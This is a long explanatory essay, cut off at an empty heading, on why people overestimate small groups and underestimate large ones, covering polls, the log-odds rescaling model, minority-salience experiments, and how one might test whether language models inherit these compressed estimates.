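# Do language models inherit human distortions in estimating group proportions and base rates?

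## How people misjudge the size of groups, and what is asked of language models

People tend to overestimate the share of a population that belongs to a small group and underestimate the share that belongs to a large one. Pollsters have found this in dozens of countries, for both controversial and uncontroversial groups. People can also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for these estimates. The models get most of their factual knowledge from text that people wrote, so they may have learned the same error.

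In January 2022 the polling firm YouGov asked two samples of 1,000 US citizens to guess what percentage of American adults belong to various groups, 43 in all. Respondents overestimated small groups, with an average guess of 27% for Muslims (about 1% in fact) and 41% for Black Americans (12%). They underestimated large groups, guessing 58% for Christians (70%) and 65% for people with at least a high school degree (89%). They came closest on groups that make up about half the population, guessing 55% for married people (51%) and 58% for parents (57%).

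These errors have little to do with how politically charged a group is. The same respondents thought that 34% of American adults are left-handed, roughly three times the real share of 10 to 12%. They also thought that 30% of the country lives in New York City, when 3% does, according to Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*. People underestimate large groups, and The Week's *You're wrong about the percentage of minorities in the U.S.* lists car owners (66% guessed, 88% true) and people who have ever flown (59% guessed, 88% true). Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same errors for everyday categories such as owning a washing machine or holding a valid passport.

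People who belong to a group don't estimate its size more accurately than others do. In the YouGov poll, Black respondents estimated that 52% of adults are Black, while everyone else estimated 39%. First-generation immigrants put their own share at 40% and non-immigrants put it at 31%, but the true figure is 14%. This casts doubt on the idea that people overestimate groups because they fear them, though researchers still dispute the cause. Guay and colleagues think people adjust uncertain answers toward a typical value, while Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that minorities also stand out in perception and memory.

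The best recent international picture comes from Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* (2024), the latest edition of a series that the polling company has run for about a decade. Ipsos interviewed 22,989 people in 30 countries in September and October 2024. Averaged over the countries, respondents guessed that immigrants make up 24% of the population, and the actual average is 11%. The question about Muslims is more telling, because their share runs from under 1% in some countries to nearly everyone in others. Americans guessed 15% against a true 1%. Respondents in Türkiye guessed 71% against 98%. People overestimate the same religion where it is rare and underestimate it where almost everybody belongs to it, which is hard to explain by anything about the religion itself. (The Turkish sample was small, about 500 people, and more urban and educated than the country, so the exact gap there deserves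 some caution.)

Some estimates depart from the usual pattern by erring away from the middle. Malaysians slightly overestimated their Muslim majority, at 70% against 66%, and respondents in India said the richest 1% own 16% of household wealth when the figure is 33%. *Overestimating immigration linked to negative attitudes*, a summary from the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, reports that people in Ireland guessed that 28% of the population was born abroad, against a highest official figure of 22%. That error fits the usual pattern. But they also thought that fewer than 20% of recent migrants from outside the EU had come for work or education, when the true figure is almost 50%. A general pull toward the middle would leave estimates of a share near one half about right, so something else, particular to the subject, must be at work.

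People's estimates also depend on how the question is presented. In March and April 2025, YouGov asked 3,906 Americans again about five groups. They overestimated the smaller groups and underestimated the larger ones, as before, except for college graduates, whose share they guessed about right. Half the respondents had first read a short note translating percentages into numbers of people (3% of adults is roughly the population of Washington State). They gave lower estimates for every group, which were more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and their average error was higher. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) reports something similar in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official inflation surveys, where people's reported beliefs depend in part on an uninformative default set by the design of the question.

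### Proportions, odds and log odds

A proportion is a part divided by the whole, so 12 people out of 100 is a proportion of 0.12, or 12%. A base rate is the proportion of a population that has some characteristic, before anyone considers evidence about the individual case. If 10 in every 1,000 patients have a disease, the base rate for the next patient is 1%.

Odds are the part divided by the rest instead of by the whole, so 12% becomes 12/88, or about 0.14. A proportion of 50% has odds of 1, and 99% has odds of 99. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the proportion. They are 0 at 50%, −2.20 at 10%, +2.20 at 90% and −4.60 at 1%. The scale has no minimum or maximum, and it spreads out small proportions. Going from 1% to 2%, which doubles a group, is about as large a step on this scale as going from 50% to 67%.

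The choice of scale changes which errors look large. In percentage points, Americans overestimated the share of Black Americans by more (29 points) than the share of Muslims (26). In log odds, the error about Muslims is more than twice as large (3.6 units against 1.6), which is consistent with the guess for Muslims being 27 times the true figure and the guess for Black Americans between three and four times.

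Compression here means that people overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones. Guesses plotted against true values form a curve in percentages but nearly a straight line in log odds. The slope of that line measures how far guesses move when the truth moves by one unit. A slope of 1 means no compression, and a slope of 0 means guesses don't change with the truth at all. The YouGov figures show how well a straight line can fit. The last column of the table gives the guess each group would get if the line were drawn through just two of them, Muslims and Christians.

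| Group (US adults) | True share | Average guess | Truth in log odds | Guess in log odds | Guess on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 1% | 27% | −4.60 | −0.99 | 27% |
| Jewish | 2% | 30% | −3.89 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Live in New York City | 3% | 30% | −3.48 | −0.85 | 33% |
| Asian American | 6% | 29% | −2.75 | −0.90 | 37% |
| Left-handed | about 11% | 34% | −2.09 | −0.66 | 40% |
| Black American | 12% | 41% | −1.99 | −0.36 | 41% |
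| Married | 51% | 55% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Christian | 70% | 58% | 0.85 | 0.32 | 58% |
| Own a car | 88% | 66% | 1.99 | 0.66 | 65% |
| High school degree or more | 89% | 65% | 2.09 | 0.62 | 65% |

The slope of this line is about 0.24, so guesses rise by roughly a quarter of a point for each point the true share rises. The line matches the true share at about 54%, which is why respondents did well on marriage and parenthood. Guesses for most groups are within three points of the line, but those for Asian Americans and left-handed people have larger residual errors, falling eight and six points below it, respectively.

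Arithmetic of this kind has two limitations. First, it uses averages, and a minority of respondents who answer at random will pull an average toward 50% even if everyone else knows the answer. YouGov notes that the medians were closer to the truth, though off in the same direction. Second, respondents did not have to make their answers consistent, and the average guesses for Christians, Jews and Muslims add up to 115% of the population.

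### Estimating, updating and choosing

Estimating a group's size from memory and using a supplied base rate are two of three tasks that writers on this subject often conflate. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a test flags 9 of those 10 but also 99 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 108 people who test positive, 9 are ill, or about 8%. Someone who answers "90%", because the test catches 90% of cases, is showing base-rate neglect, which means giving the known base rate less weight than Bayes' rule, the formula for combining it with new evidence, requires. This is different from misjudging how common the disease is, because the problem gave that number. In log odds, Bayes' rule is addition: −4.60 for the base rate plus 2.20 for the positive test makes −2.40, which is 8%. Giving the base rate half its weight produces an answer near 47%. Ignoring it produces 90%, far beyond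 any middle value toward which an uncertain guess might drift.

Weighting a probability in a choice is different from estimating it. A person may know that a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of paying $1,000, and so is worth $10 on average, and still pay $40 for it. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain risky choices, describes this with a probability weighting function, a curve that gives small probabilities more weight than their face value and large ones less. The curve looks very much like the one for group sizes, but a person whose choices follow it may still know the odds correctly.

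The resemblance may be more than a coincidence. In experiments on risky choice, belief updating and economic forecasts, Enke and Graeber (2023, *Cognitive uncertainty*) found that people who were unsure of their own reasoning gave answers closer to an intermediate value in all three. Even if the tasks share a cause, they are still separate tasks, and similar curves can have different causes. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources of error for an observer who registers a probability with some noise and then makes the best estimate available. The first is the edge of the scale. A noisy reading near 0 can be far off in only one direction, so the best estimate shifts inward, most strongly at the very ends. The second arises if the observer registers probabilities near 0 and 1 more precisely than those in between. This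 also inflates small values and shrinks large ones, but the error fades at the ends. Tong and colleagues compared five classes of model on tasks of judging frequencies, setting prices and making choices. When 86 people judged the percentage of black or white dots in a display, only the models with uneven precision reproduced the shape of their errors. Telling such mechanisms apart requires data close to 0% and 100%, which a handful of survey questions rarely provides.

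### How a language model produces a percentage

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. If a user asks what percentage of American adults are Muslim, then when the answer reaches the number, "1" might have a probability of 0.8 and "3" a probability of 0.1. These probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the network over an enormous body of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. That text contains census tables and encyclopaedia entries, but also people's wrong guesses and news stories that print the guess beside the true figure. Human raters or automated graders then score whole answers, and developers adjust the network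 further to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, such as dividing a head count by the total population. Some can search the web, and may then take the figure directly from a page and rely little on stored knowledge.

Researchers can measure a model's estimate of a group's size in more than one way. The stated estimate is the percentage the model writes when asked for one. Sampled answers come from asking a question repeatedly. For example, a researcher can ask the model a thousand times to name the religion of a randomly chosen American adult and count how often it answers "Muslim", or get the same information from the token probabilities. The two measures need not agree, since a model can write "about 1%" every time it is asked for a percentage and still answer "Muslim" 5% of the time.

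### What is asked of the models

Are language models' errors compressed? If so, are they compressed in the same way as people's errors? And do they come from the human text in the models' training data? Each question needs its own evidence, and a yes to the first doesn't settle the other two.

Any system that works from incomplete information and keeps its average error low will compress its estimates, pulling extreme values toward the middle, as the noisy observer described by Tong and colleagues does. A language model whose training text contained only correct figures, but too few of them, could therefore have a slope below 1 without having seen any human mistakes.

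To resemble people's estimates, a model's estimates should have a similar slope, cross the line of accurate estimates at a similar point and, above all, show the same residual errors on the same items. A model that put left-handed people below its own general line, as Americans do, would more strongly suggest a resemblance than one that only guessed too high for every small group. The human distortion used for comparison also needs to be specified, because it depends on who answered which question. YouGov's respondents put American Muslims at 27% in 2022, while Ipsos's respondents put them at 15% in 2024. A line through the Ipsos answers about Muslims in the United States and Türkiye has a slope of about 0.31 instead of 0.24.

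Even a close match between human and model errors would not establish where the model's errors came from. People and models may both be badly informed about the same obscure groups, and they may hedge for different reasons. Showing that the errors came from human text would require an intervention, such as training otherwise identical models on text with and without the mistaken figures, or at least a way to trace particular errors to particular passages. A lack of compression would not rule out inherited errors either, because a model could have a slope of 1 across hundreds of groups and still repeat the Irish public's mistake about why migrants came.

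## The view that people know roughly the truth and rescale their answers

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argued that most of the error in survey estimates of group size comes from turning an impression into a number. An American who guesses that 27% of adults are Muslim may believe that figure, or may have a fair sense that Muslims are rare and lose much of that accuracy when giving a percentage. In their account, a person first takes in information through the news, acquaintances and daily life, then forms an impression of how large the group is, and finally converts that impression into a percentage when a pollster asks for one. Error can enter at any step, but political scientists and journalists had mostly attributed wrong answers to wrong impressions and looked for a cause particular to the group, such as fear of immigrants or the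 number of gay characters on television.

The errors follow the size of the group, which is hard to explain by fear or news coverage. Countries differ in which groups they fear and which ones fill the news, so errors from those causes should also differ between countries. The same pattern appears in laboratory tasks that have nothing to do with society, such as judging how many letters in a sequence are an "A" or how many dots on a screen are white.

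### Why it can be sensible to shrink an estimate

Landy and colleagues explain the idea with trees. Suppose a walker comes across an unfamiliar species, and the first three specimens are exceptionally tall. The walker has seen many other trees, few of them anywhere near that height, so these three are probably tall partly by luck. A better guess for the species' average height is therefore somewhere between the height of a typical tree and the average of the three. If the first three had been tiny, the same reasoning would put the guess above their average.

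People estimate the sizes of groups in the same way. Cambodian Americans make up about 0.07% of the US population, and someone who has rarely met one might have the impression that they make up well under 1%. But that person also knows that most groups people are asked about are much larger, and that they may have met Cambodian Americans without realising it, so they raise their guess. They would lower their guess for a majority group.

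This rescaling creates predictable errors for very small and very large groups, but it can still reduce error overall. Suppose that, in log odds, a person's impressions are right on average but have noise with a variance of 1, and the true sizes of groups vary around a typical value, also with a variance of 1. If the person reports each impression unchanged, the mean squared error is 1. If they move each impression halfway toward the typical value, the noise is halved, which reduces its variance to 0.25. Moving the estimates away from the true sizes adds another 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.5.

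Halfway is the best compromise here because the noise in the impressions has the same variance as the group sizes. In general, the best weight for an impression is the variance of group sizes divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance, so a noisier impression should get less weight. Statisticians deliberately shrink estimates for this reason, in techniques such as ridge regression. Landy and colleagues remark that if this is rational for social scientists, it should be equally rational for the people they survey.

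What the typical value should be is less obvious. Brower and Landy (2018), in *Bias in the Self-Knowledge of Global Communities*, use 50%. Someone with no information, to whom every percentage seems equally likely, minimizes their average error by guessing the middle. Also, every group has a complement (for Asian Americans, everybody else), so the sizes of all possible groups average 50%. But people don't encounter all groups equally often. Landy and colleagues concede that the media may discuss prominent minorities more than their complements, in which case the typical group in a person's memory would be smaller than half the population.

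### From a proportion to an answer

The rescaling model starts with the proportion p and turns it into log odds:

r = log(p/(1−p))

Landy and colleagues assume that the mind does something similar, because in many experiments people seem to compare a part with the rest, not with the whole, and to register most quantities on a roughly logarithmic scale. The model then takes a weighted average of this value and the prior expectation:

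r′ = γr + (1−γ) log δ

Here δ is the prior expectation written as odds, so a prior of 50% means δ = 1 and log δ = 0. The weight γ is the slope, and at γ = 0 people would give the prior expectation for every group. The last step turns r′ back into a proportion, e^r′/(1+e^r′). Since e^r′ equals δ^(1−γ) × (p/(1−p))^γ, multiplying top and bottom by (1−p)^γ gives the formula in its usual form:

ψ(p) = δ^(1−γ) p^γ / (δ^(1−γ) p^γ + (1−p)^γ)

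With γ = 0.5 and a prior of 50%, the formula halves the log odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A group of 1% has log odds of −4.60, and half of that is −2.30, which gives odds of about 0.1 and an answer of 9%. Similarly, 12% becomes 27%, 70% becomes 60%, and 50% stays the same. Near the ends of the scale, the error gets smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. The answer for a group of 1% is nine times the true value, and the answer for a group of 0.01% is about 1%, a hundred times the true value.

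The table compares these predictions with the average guesses in YouGov's 2022 poll. The last column uses a lower weight and a slightly higher prior, both taken from the line drawn earlier through the guesses for Muslims and Christians.

| Group (US adults) | True share | Predicted with γ = 0.5, prior 50% | Average guess | Predicted with γ = 0.24, prior 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 1% | 9% | 27% | 27% |
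| Live in New York City | 3% | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| Black American | 12% | 27% | 41% | 41% |
| Own a gun | 32% | 41% | 54% | 48% |
| Christian | 70% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Read a book in the past year | 77% | 65% | 50% | 60% |
| Own a car | 88% | 73% | 66% | 65% |

Giving the truth half the weight gets the direction right for every group but leaves errors of 13 to 18 points on the smaller ones. With a weight of 0.24, most of those errors disappear, though guns and books still stand out. Danielle Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, fitted a straight line to the same poll in plain percentages and found only three groups for which people's estimates were clearly further from the truth than the general pattern predicts: gun owners, obese people and people who had read a book.

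Rescaling alone can't explain the answer about books, because it moves an impression toward the prior expectation but never past it. The true figure was 77% and the prior was 54%, yet respondents answered 50%. The average answer for gun owners equaled the prior, which under rescaling alone would mean that people knew nothing about gun ownership. Something particular to these subjects must be adding to the error, though it need not be a false belief in every case. Navarro suggests that the error about obesity may only reflect the difference between the medical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word.

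If people weight their impressions in the best possible way, a weight of 0.24 also implies that the noise in those impressions has about three times the variance of the group sizes themselves. A person with impressions that poor does not know roughly the truth in any ordinary sense. The public as a whole still might, because averaging across people cancels out the noise in their impressions but not the pull toward the prior expectation.

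### What is left of the errors in large surveys

Landy and colleagues tested the model on two public surveys that earlier writers had treated as evidence of ignorance about particular groups. In August 2014, Ipsos asked 11,527 people in 14 countries how many of every 100 people in their country belonged to groups such as Muslims, Christians, immigrants, the unemployed and people over 65. Of the 98 average estimates, 95 were too high for small groups or too low for large ones. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 17 percentage points when the estimates were compared with the true figures, and 6 points when they were compared with what people with accurate impressions would say after rescaling them. The European Social Survey had asked 38,339 people in 20 countries how many people in their country were born abroad, and for those estimates the error fell from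 9 points to 5.

The Ipsos result is the stronger evidence because a single curve with two adjustable numbers removes most of the error from estimates about seven different subjects. The European data concern only immigrants, and a curve fitted to guesses from 20 countries will also account for any exaggeration of immigration shared by those countries. A good fit there is therefore little evidence for or against such an exaggeration.

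The reanalysis reaches nearly the opposite of the usual conclusion about immigration. Every country in the 2014 Ipsos poll overestimated its immigrant population, in some cases by a factor of eight. Yet most countries' estimates fell below the rescaling curve, which means that people gave lower figures for immigrants than for other groups of the same size. An explanation based on xenophobia would then have to account for why people didn't overestimate immigrants even more. Landy and colleagues also report that allowing for rescaling changed the direction of the error in 43 of 98 cases in the Ipsos data and 9 of 20 in the European data. But a curve fitted through the middle of a cloud of points leaves about half of them on each side, so close to half the errors would change direction whatever caused them. The position of immigration relative to other groups is more informative than these counts.

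Brower and Landy extended the model to represent misbelief as well. They added a multiplier for how common a group seems to people before they rescale, where 1 means their impression is accurate. They then fitted the model to Ipsos polls from 14 countries in 2014, 27 in 2015 and 33 in 2016. The overestimation of Muslims was compatible with accurate or slightly low impressions in all but two countries. People's impressions of teenage pregnancy and of the number of elderly people also looked accurate, and their impressions of immigration looked accurate in 2014 and too low in 2015.

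One of their findings serves as a check on the method. People in most countries seemed to have an inflated impression of how many people in their country had regular access to a computer. Ipsos had run the polls online, so every respondent had such access, and probably most of their friends did too. The multiplier therefore detected a distortion with an obvious cause. The conclusions about immigration are shakier, because they depend on fixing the prior expectation at 50%. If people expect a typical group to be smaller than that, rescaling raises their answers less, and an estimate that seemed to reflect too low an impression of immigration could come from an accurate one.

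The largest test is a 2025 study by Guay and colleagues, with roughly 100,000 estimates of the sizes of groups including African Americans, Latinos, Muslims, Jews, immigrants and LGBTQ people. The rescaling model did far better than older explanations based on attitudes toward particular groups, and it accounted for much of the systematic error. The study's questions about passports and washing machines serve as a control. Few people have a motive to exaggerate the number of passport holders, who also get little television coverage. If fear or coverage caused most of the error, estimates for racial groups should have been visibly worse than estimates for groups like these, but people made the same errors on both.

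The similarity between people's errors about Muslims and their errors about washing machines is strong evidence against explaining each group's error separately. It is weaker evidence that people's impressions are accurate, because the same similarity would appear if people had compressed impressions of all groups, politically charged or not.

### Whether less certain people rescale more

If people shrink their estimates because they are uncertain, those who are less certain should shrink them more. Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *The psychophysics of society*, looked for this in individual answers instead of national averages. They asked 400 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs to estimate 24 proportions. Some concerned the usual charged topics, and others were deliberately neutral, such as the share of the population living east of the Mississippi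 or aged between 0 and 94. On average, participants overestimated the size of all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated all 10 that made up more.

Allowing for rescaling removed a good part of the error, though perhaps less than the paper reports. Marghetis and colleagues write that the root-mean-square error fell by half, from 0.043 to 0.017. But a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average absolute error, which was 13.8 points, or 0.138. If the reported figures are mean squared errors, the typical error fell from about 21 points to 13, or by somewhat more than a third. The model also gave each participant a separate weight and prior expectation, which makes it easier to fit 24 answers well.

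The correction reversed the apparent error for some groups. According to the census, 88% of American adults have a high school diploma, and participants guessed 73%. People who knew the true figure and rescaled it as they did other percentages would have said 69%, so participants may have overestimated how many Americans finish school, even though their stated guess was too low. For Asian Americans, an apparent overestimate became an underestimate.

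People who scored lower on a short test of political knowledge or a test of numerical reasoning rescaled more. Age, gender, party and education had no significant relation to rescaling once the analysis included these scores. The theory predicts more rescaling among people with lower scores, but so do other theories. People who know little about politics probably have worse impressions of society as well as less confidence in them, and people who struggle with numbers may be more likely to answer at random. The finding that people who feel threatened by minorities give higher estimates of their size also has more than one explanation. Landy and colleagues point out that these people might be more prejudiced or only less certain, and that either would raise their answers.

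Experiments can separate uncertainty from ignorance by controlling what people see. In *Scaling Uncertainty in Visual Perception and Estimation Tasks*, Schille-Hudson and Landy manipulated uncertainty in two experiments in which people estimated dots. The results supported the assumption that people hedge uncertain information toward a prior expectation. This evidence is cleaner than a correlation with test scores, but the participants were judging a display in front of them, whereas people form impressions of a whole country over years, from sources that may be lopsided.

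In YouGov's 2025 experiment, a short note about population figures lowered people's estimates for every group. This fits the model if the note lowered people's prior expectations rather than making them more certain. Greater certainty would have lowered estimates for small groups and raised them for large ones. Respondents may have taken the note's examples, 3% and 20%, as a hint about what sort of number to expect.

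### The same curve in choices about risk

Before researchers applied the formula to surveys, psychologists and economists had used it, sometimes with small changes, as a probability weighting function for choices about risk. On the rescaling view, the formula fits both because someone who is unsure what a 1% chance amounts to moves it toward a more ordinary probability, just as someone unsure about a 1% group moves it toward a more ordinary size. Enke and Graeber found that people who doubt their own reasoning give more intermediate answers, which is consistent with this explanation.

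Tong, Hoang and colleagues generalized this in 2025. They let the precision of their noisy observer's readings vary along the scale, without assuming log odds in advance, and worked out the resulting pattern of errors. Equal noise everywhere on a log-odds scale means finer precision near 0% and 100% in ordinary proportions, because the log-odds scale stretches those regions. They found that only models with uneven precision reproduced people's errors about coloured dots, which indirectly supports the first step of the rescaling formula. They also showed that the formula belongs to a family in which the pull need not be constant in log odds. Other theories produce similar curves through different mechanisms. In the Bayesian Sampler, for example, people judge a probability by calling a few examples to mind.

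### What a good fit to averages can't settle

Navarro accepts that people know which groups are larger than others, but shows that random answers can produce the curve without any rescaling. In one simulation, half of the answers are exactly right and the other half are random numbers between 0% and 100%. The average answer is then half the true share plus 25 points, which comes to about 26% for Muslims, 31% for Black Americans, 60% for Christians and 69% for car owners. These are within three points of people's actual average answers, except the figure for Black Americans, which is ten points too low. When she made some questions harder than others by varying the share of random answers, the simulated averages also scattered around the line about as much as the real ones.

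Navarro doesn't believe the simulation describes real people, and the poll's medians rule out its simplest form. If half the respondents had known the right answer, the median guess for Muslims would have been close to 1%. It was 20%, and the median for Jewish Americans was 25%, so most people guessed too high. Random answers may still exaggerate the effect in the averages. With a prior of 50%, a weight of about 0.22 turns 1% into the average guess of 27%, while a weight of about 0.30 turns it into the median of 20%. Landy and colleagues also acknowledge that even if every person follows the formula exactly, the average of their answers generally does not. The individual-level study by Marghetis and colleagues partly addresses this problem.

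A more basic problem is that the reanalyses assume people have accurate impressions and then ask how well rescaling would account for their answers. A good fit shows only that this assumption is consistent with the data. Brower and Landy admit that their model can't separate misbelief from uncertainty using a single answer. Someone who says that a group of 1% makes up 9% may see the group accurately and give that impression half the weight, or may be quite certain and think the group is about ten times as common as it is.

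Comparing many groups can reveal misbeliefs only if they differ from group to group. If people had inflated impressions of all small groups, perhaps because rare things are more noticeable, as Kardosh and Sklar argue, the fitted curve would absorb the inflation and the residual errors would still be small. Landy and colleagues say topic-specific biases are likely to be widespread, but smaller than other researchers had thought.

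Whether people know roughly the truth also depends on what counts as a belief. In the Bayesian version of the theory, a person combines a noisy impression with a prior expectation because the combination is a better guide to the truth than the impression alone. The combined figure is then that person's best judgement, the one they should bet on, so it seems odd to say that they really know the group is smaller. The claim that people know roughly the truth makes most sense if the pull toward the middle happens only when someone has to write down a percentage. Landy and colleagues leave open whether people vote on the basis of the impression or the number.

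Brower and Landy recommend asking people to rank groups by size instead of estimating percentages, since rescaling changes the numbers but keeps the order. People do well at this. YouGov's respondents put transgender people at 21% and vegetarians at 30%, when the true shares are about 1% and 5%, so both guesses were far too high but in the right order. A correct ranking shows that people know something, but a person with compressed beliefs would also rank the groups correctly. Navarro mentions experiments that infer what people know from their choices, and in many of these people appear to underestimate rare categories. That would suggest that much of the overestimation comes from having to state a number, but she warns that the logic of those tasks is very different.

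Another possible test is to tell people the true percentage. Landy and colleagues reason that this may change little if people already have an accurate impression. In a 2025 experiment, YouGov showed half the respondents the true sizes of the groups after they had guessed, and this had only very minor effects on their views about gun laws and which bathrooms transgender people may use. But the result would be the same if people had been badly wrong about the numbers and their opinions had never depended on them.

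## The view that people really hold wrong beliefs about group sizes

Many social scientists take people's survey answers closer to face value, as evidence that people held wrong beliefs about the country's makeup long before they were surveyed. The older explanations for these beliefs are that people feel threatened by a group, see a lot of it in the news, or know many of its members. A newer one is that rare things attract attention, so people notice and remember members of small groups more than their numbers warrant.

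### Threat, news coverage and contact

People may overestimate the size of groups that worry them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* summarizes six studies of this idea that Rebecca Ponce de Leon, Jacqueline Rifkin and Richard Larrick published in 2022. In one, 368 heterosexual participants imagined a company of 500 people. They read that 30 out of 100 employees had reported being gay, or having green eyes, and then estimated the share in the whole company. They were more likely to overestimate the share of gay employees than the share with green eyes. The natural answer was 30% in both cases, so a general tendency to shift estimates toward the middle can't explain the difference. But participants may have reasoned that gay employees were more likely than green-eyed ones to hide the trait in a workplace survey.

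Another of the six studies avoids this problem. Participants reported more "immigrant neighbourhoods" on a map of a fictitious county if they had read that a local immigrant group's values threatened American culture. Ponce de Leon and colleagues compare the mind to a smoke alarm, which should go off too often rather than too rarely.

Threat explains less of the error in national polls. People overestimate their own groups too, as Black respondents did in YouGov's 2022 poll. Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, expected right-wing people in Britain to give higher figures for migrants and benefit claimants, but right-wing respondents gave slightly lower ones. When YouGov asked Americans again in 2025, those who gave higher estimates of the transgender population were somewhat less likely to want restrictions on which bathrooms transgender people may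 use, although among Democrats they were more likely to want them.

News coverage could mislead people about group sizes without frightening them. Reporters often mention that someone belongs to a minority but not that someone belongs to the majority, according to *The Minority Dilemma in Communication* (2025), so minority labels appear too often in negative stories such as crime reports. Personal contact could also mislead people if they judge the country by the people they know.

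Social contact may matter more for estimates of nearby populations, and media coverage for estimates of the whole country. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, asked 866 Americans to estimate the share of people of colour in their social circle, neighbourhood, city, state and country. They counted an estimate as too high if it was more than 1.1 times the census figure. White respondents with people of colour in their social circle overestimated more often for their neighbourhood and city, but hardly more often for the country. Overestimation for the country was more closely associated with how much news about people of colour respondents thought they had seen. But people who often followed the news were less likely to overestimate, while frequent social media users were more likely to.

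These are correlations, and someone who thinks the country has many people of colour may also remember more news about them. Eminente and colleagues also ran their significance tests on 1,000 resampled versions of the same answers, which can make a small difference look decisive. The survey doesn't rule out rescaling either. Overestimation was more common for the state and the country than for the neighbourhood and the city, as rescaling predicts if people are less sure about larger areas.

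### Why rare faces might seem common

Rasha Kardosh and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people misjudge the size of minorities for a more basic reason: unexpected things draw more attention, which gives them more weight in memory. In Hebrew University's *Seeing Members of Minority Groups Everywhere*, Kardosh gives the example of a shopper who sees a bottle of laundry detergent among the potatoes. Members of a minority would likewise stand out in a crowd, whatever anyone feels about them, which psychologists call salience.

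Kardosh's team ran 12 experiments with 942 participants in the United States and Israel, and 82.6% of the participants overestimated the minority's share, as Scientific American reported. In the main experiments, American participants saw 20 grids of 100 photographs of Black and White faces, each for two seconds, and then estimated the percentages. When 25% of the faces were Black, both White and Black participants estimated 43% on average. When 45% were Black, White participants estimated 59% and Black participants 56%. Participants also overestimated when they answered right after each grid, so the error doesn't need time to build up in memory.

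Other experiments took place at the Hebrew University, where about 9% of students were Palestinian citizens of Israel. Jewish students estimated the Palestinian share at 32%, and Palestinian students estimated it at 36%. In a separate task, students were quicker to spot pictures of women in Muslim headscarves than in Jewish ones. This fits the idea that the rarer group draws more attention, although the two styles of scarf may also differ in visibility.

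The researchers found no relation between participants' attitudes and their estimates, which counts against threat as the cause. News coverage and contact can also explain little of the error, because the grids showed participants everything they needed to know. But the errors could still arise when participants turn what they saw into an answer. Someone who has seen a grid for two seconds is unsure how many of the faces were Black, and rescaling can turn 25% into 43% if they start with an expectation of 50% and give what they saw a quarter of the weight.

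### Two results that rescaling should not produce

In their February 2026 letter, Kardosh and Sklar cite two of these experiments as evidence that rescaling isn't the whole explanation. In one, 45% of the faces were Black, but the average estimate was 59%. Rescaling never moves an estimate past the prior expectation. If, as Kardosh and Sklar assume, nobody expects a minority to make up more than half of a population, rescaling can't raise an estimate from 45% to 59%.

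The argument depends on that assumption, because the formula can produce almost any answer if the prior is free to vary. One rescaling curve can pass through both of the White participants' averages (43% for a true 25% and 59% for a true 45%) only if the prior is about 84%. The Black participants' averages require a prior of about 70%. Participants seem to have had no reason to expect so many Black faces, so the assumption looks safe. Random answers can't explain the 59% average either, because they only pull an average toward 50%.

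In the other experiment, Kardosh's team showed 100 White participants grids in which 25% of the faces were Black and grids in which 25% were White. Participants overestimated both minorities, but overestimated the Black faces more. If their expectations had come from American society, they would have expected few Black faces and many White ones, so rescaling should have produced a higher estimate for White faces. With half the weight on the truth, for instance, a prior of 12% for Black faces turns 25% into 18%, while a prior of 60% for White faces turns 25% into 41%. If participants had instead expected an even split, rescaling would have produced no difference between the two estimates. Kardosh and Sklar conclude that rescaling could explain the result only if people expected minorities to be more common than majorities.

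A simpler possibility is that visual contrast, rather than rescaling or society, explains the difference between estimates for Black and White faces. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, accept that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, such as a few blue marbles among red ones. But they point out that the grids had a white background, against which darker faces stand out more. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background for some and a black one for others, and found that the difference between Black and White faces depended on the background. They then replaced the faces with dark and light grey discs and found the same pattern in another 195 people.

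This objection was made about a different experiment, but it may also apply to the grids with 45% Black faces. If those grids also had a white background, contrast could have helped push the estimates past 50%. The error would still lie in what people saw, which is a problem for rescaling, but it would be due partly to the background and less to the rarity of the faces.

In *Reply to Gayet et al*, Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin (2022) maintained that minority salience is both social and cognitive. They had also repeated their experiment with a preregistered plan, and participants again overestimated Black faces more than White ones. That makes the result more reliable, but it doesn't settle the cause, which Gayet and colleagues had questioned.

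The two camps later tested the question together in two preregistered experiments, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported in June 2026 in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Language models helped to set out the disagreement and suggest designs, which the researchers then refined. The experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of participants' communities. People overestimated minority faces in general, and more so when the same group was also a minority in their own community. Contrast alone can't explain this, because a face has the same contrast with the screen whoever looks at it. Rescaling toward what people are used to predicts the opposite, since someone who seldom meets members of a group should expect to see few of them. After seeing the results, the two camps became closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

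Guay and colleagues, whose 2025 paper prompted the February letter, don't appear to have published a reply. Someone defending their position could still object that judging a hundred faces on a screen is very different from estimating the makeup of a country. The experiments show that perception can make a minority seem larger than it is, but not how much of respondents' error in a national poll comes from perception.

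### Majorities that people take for minorities

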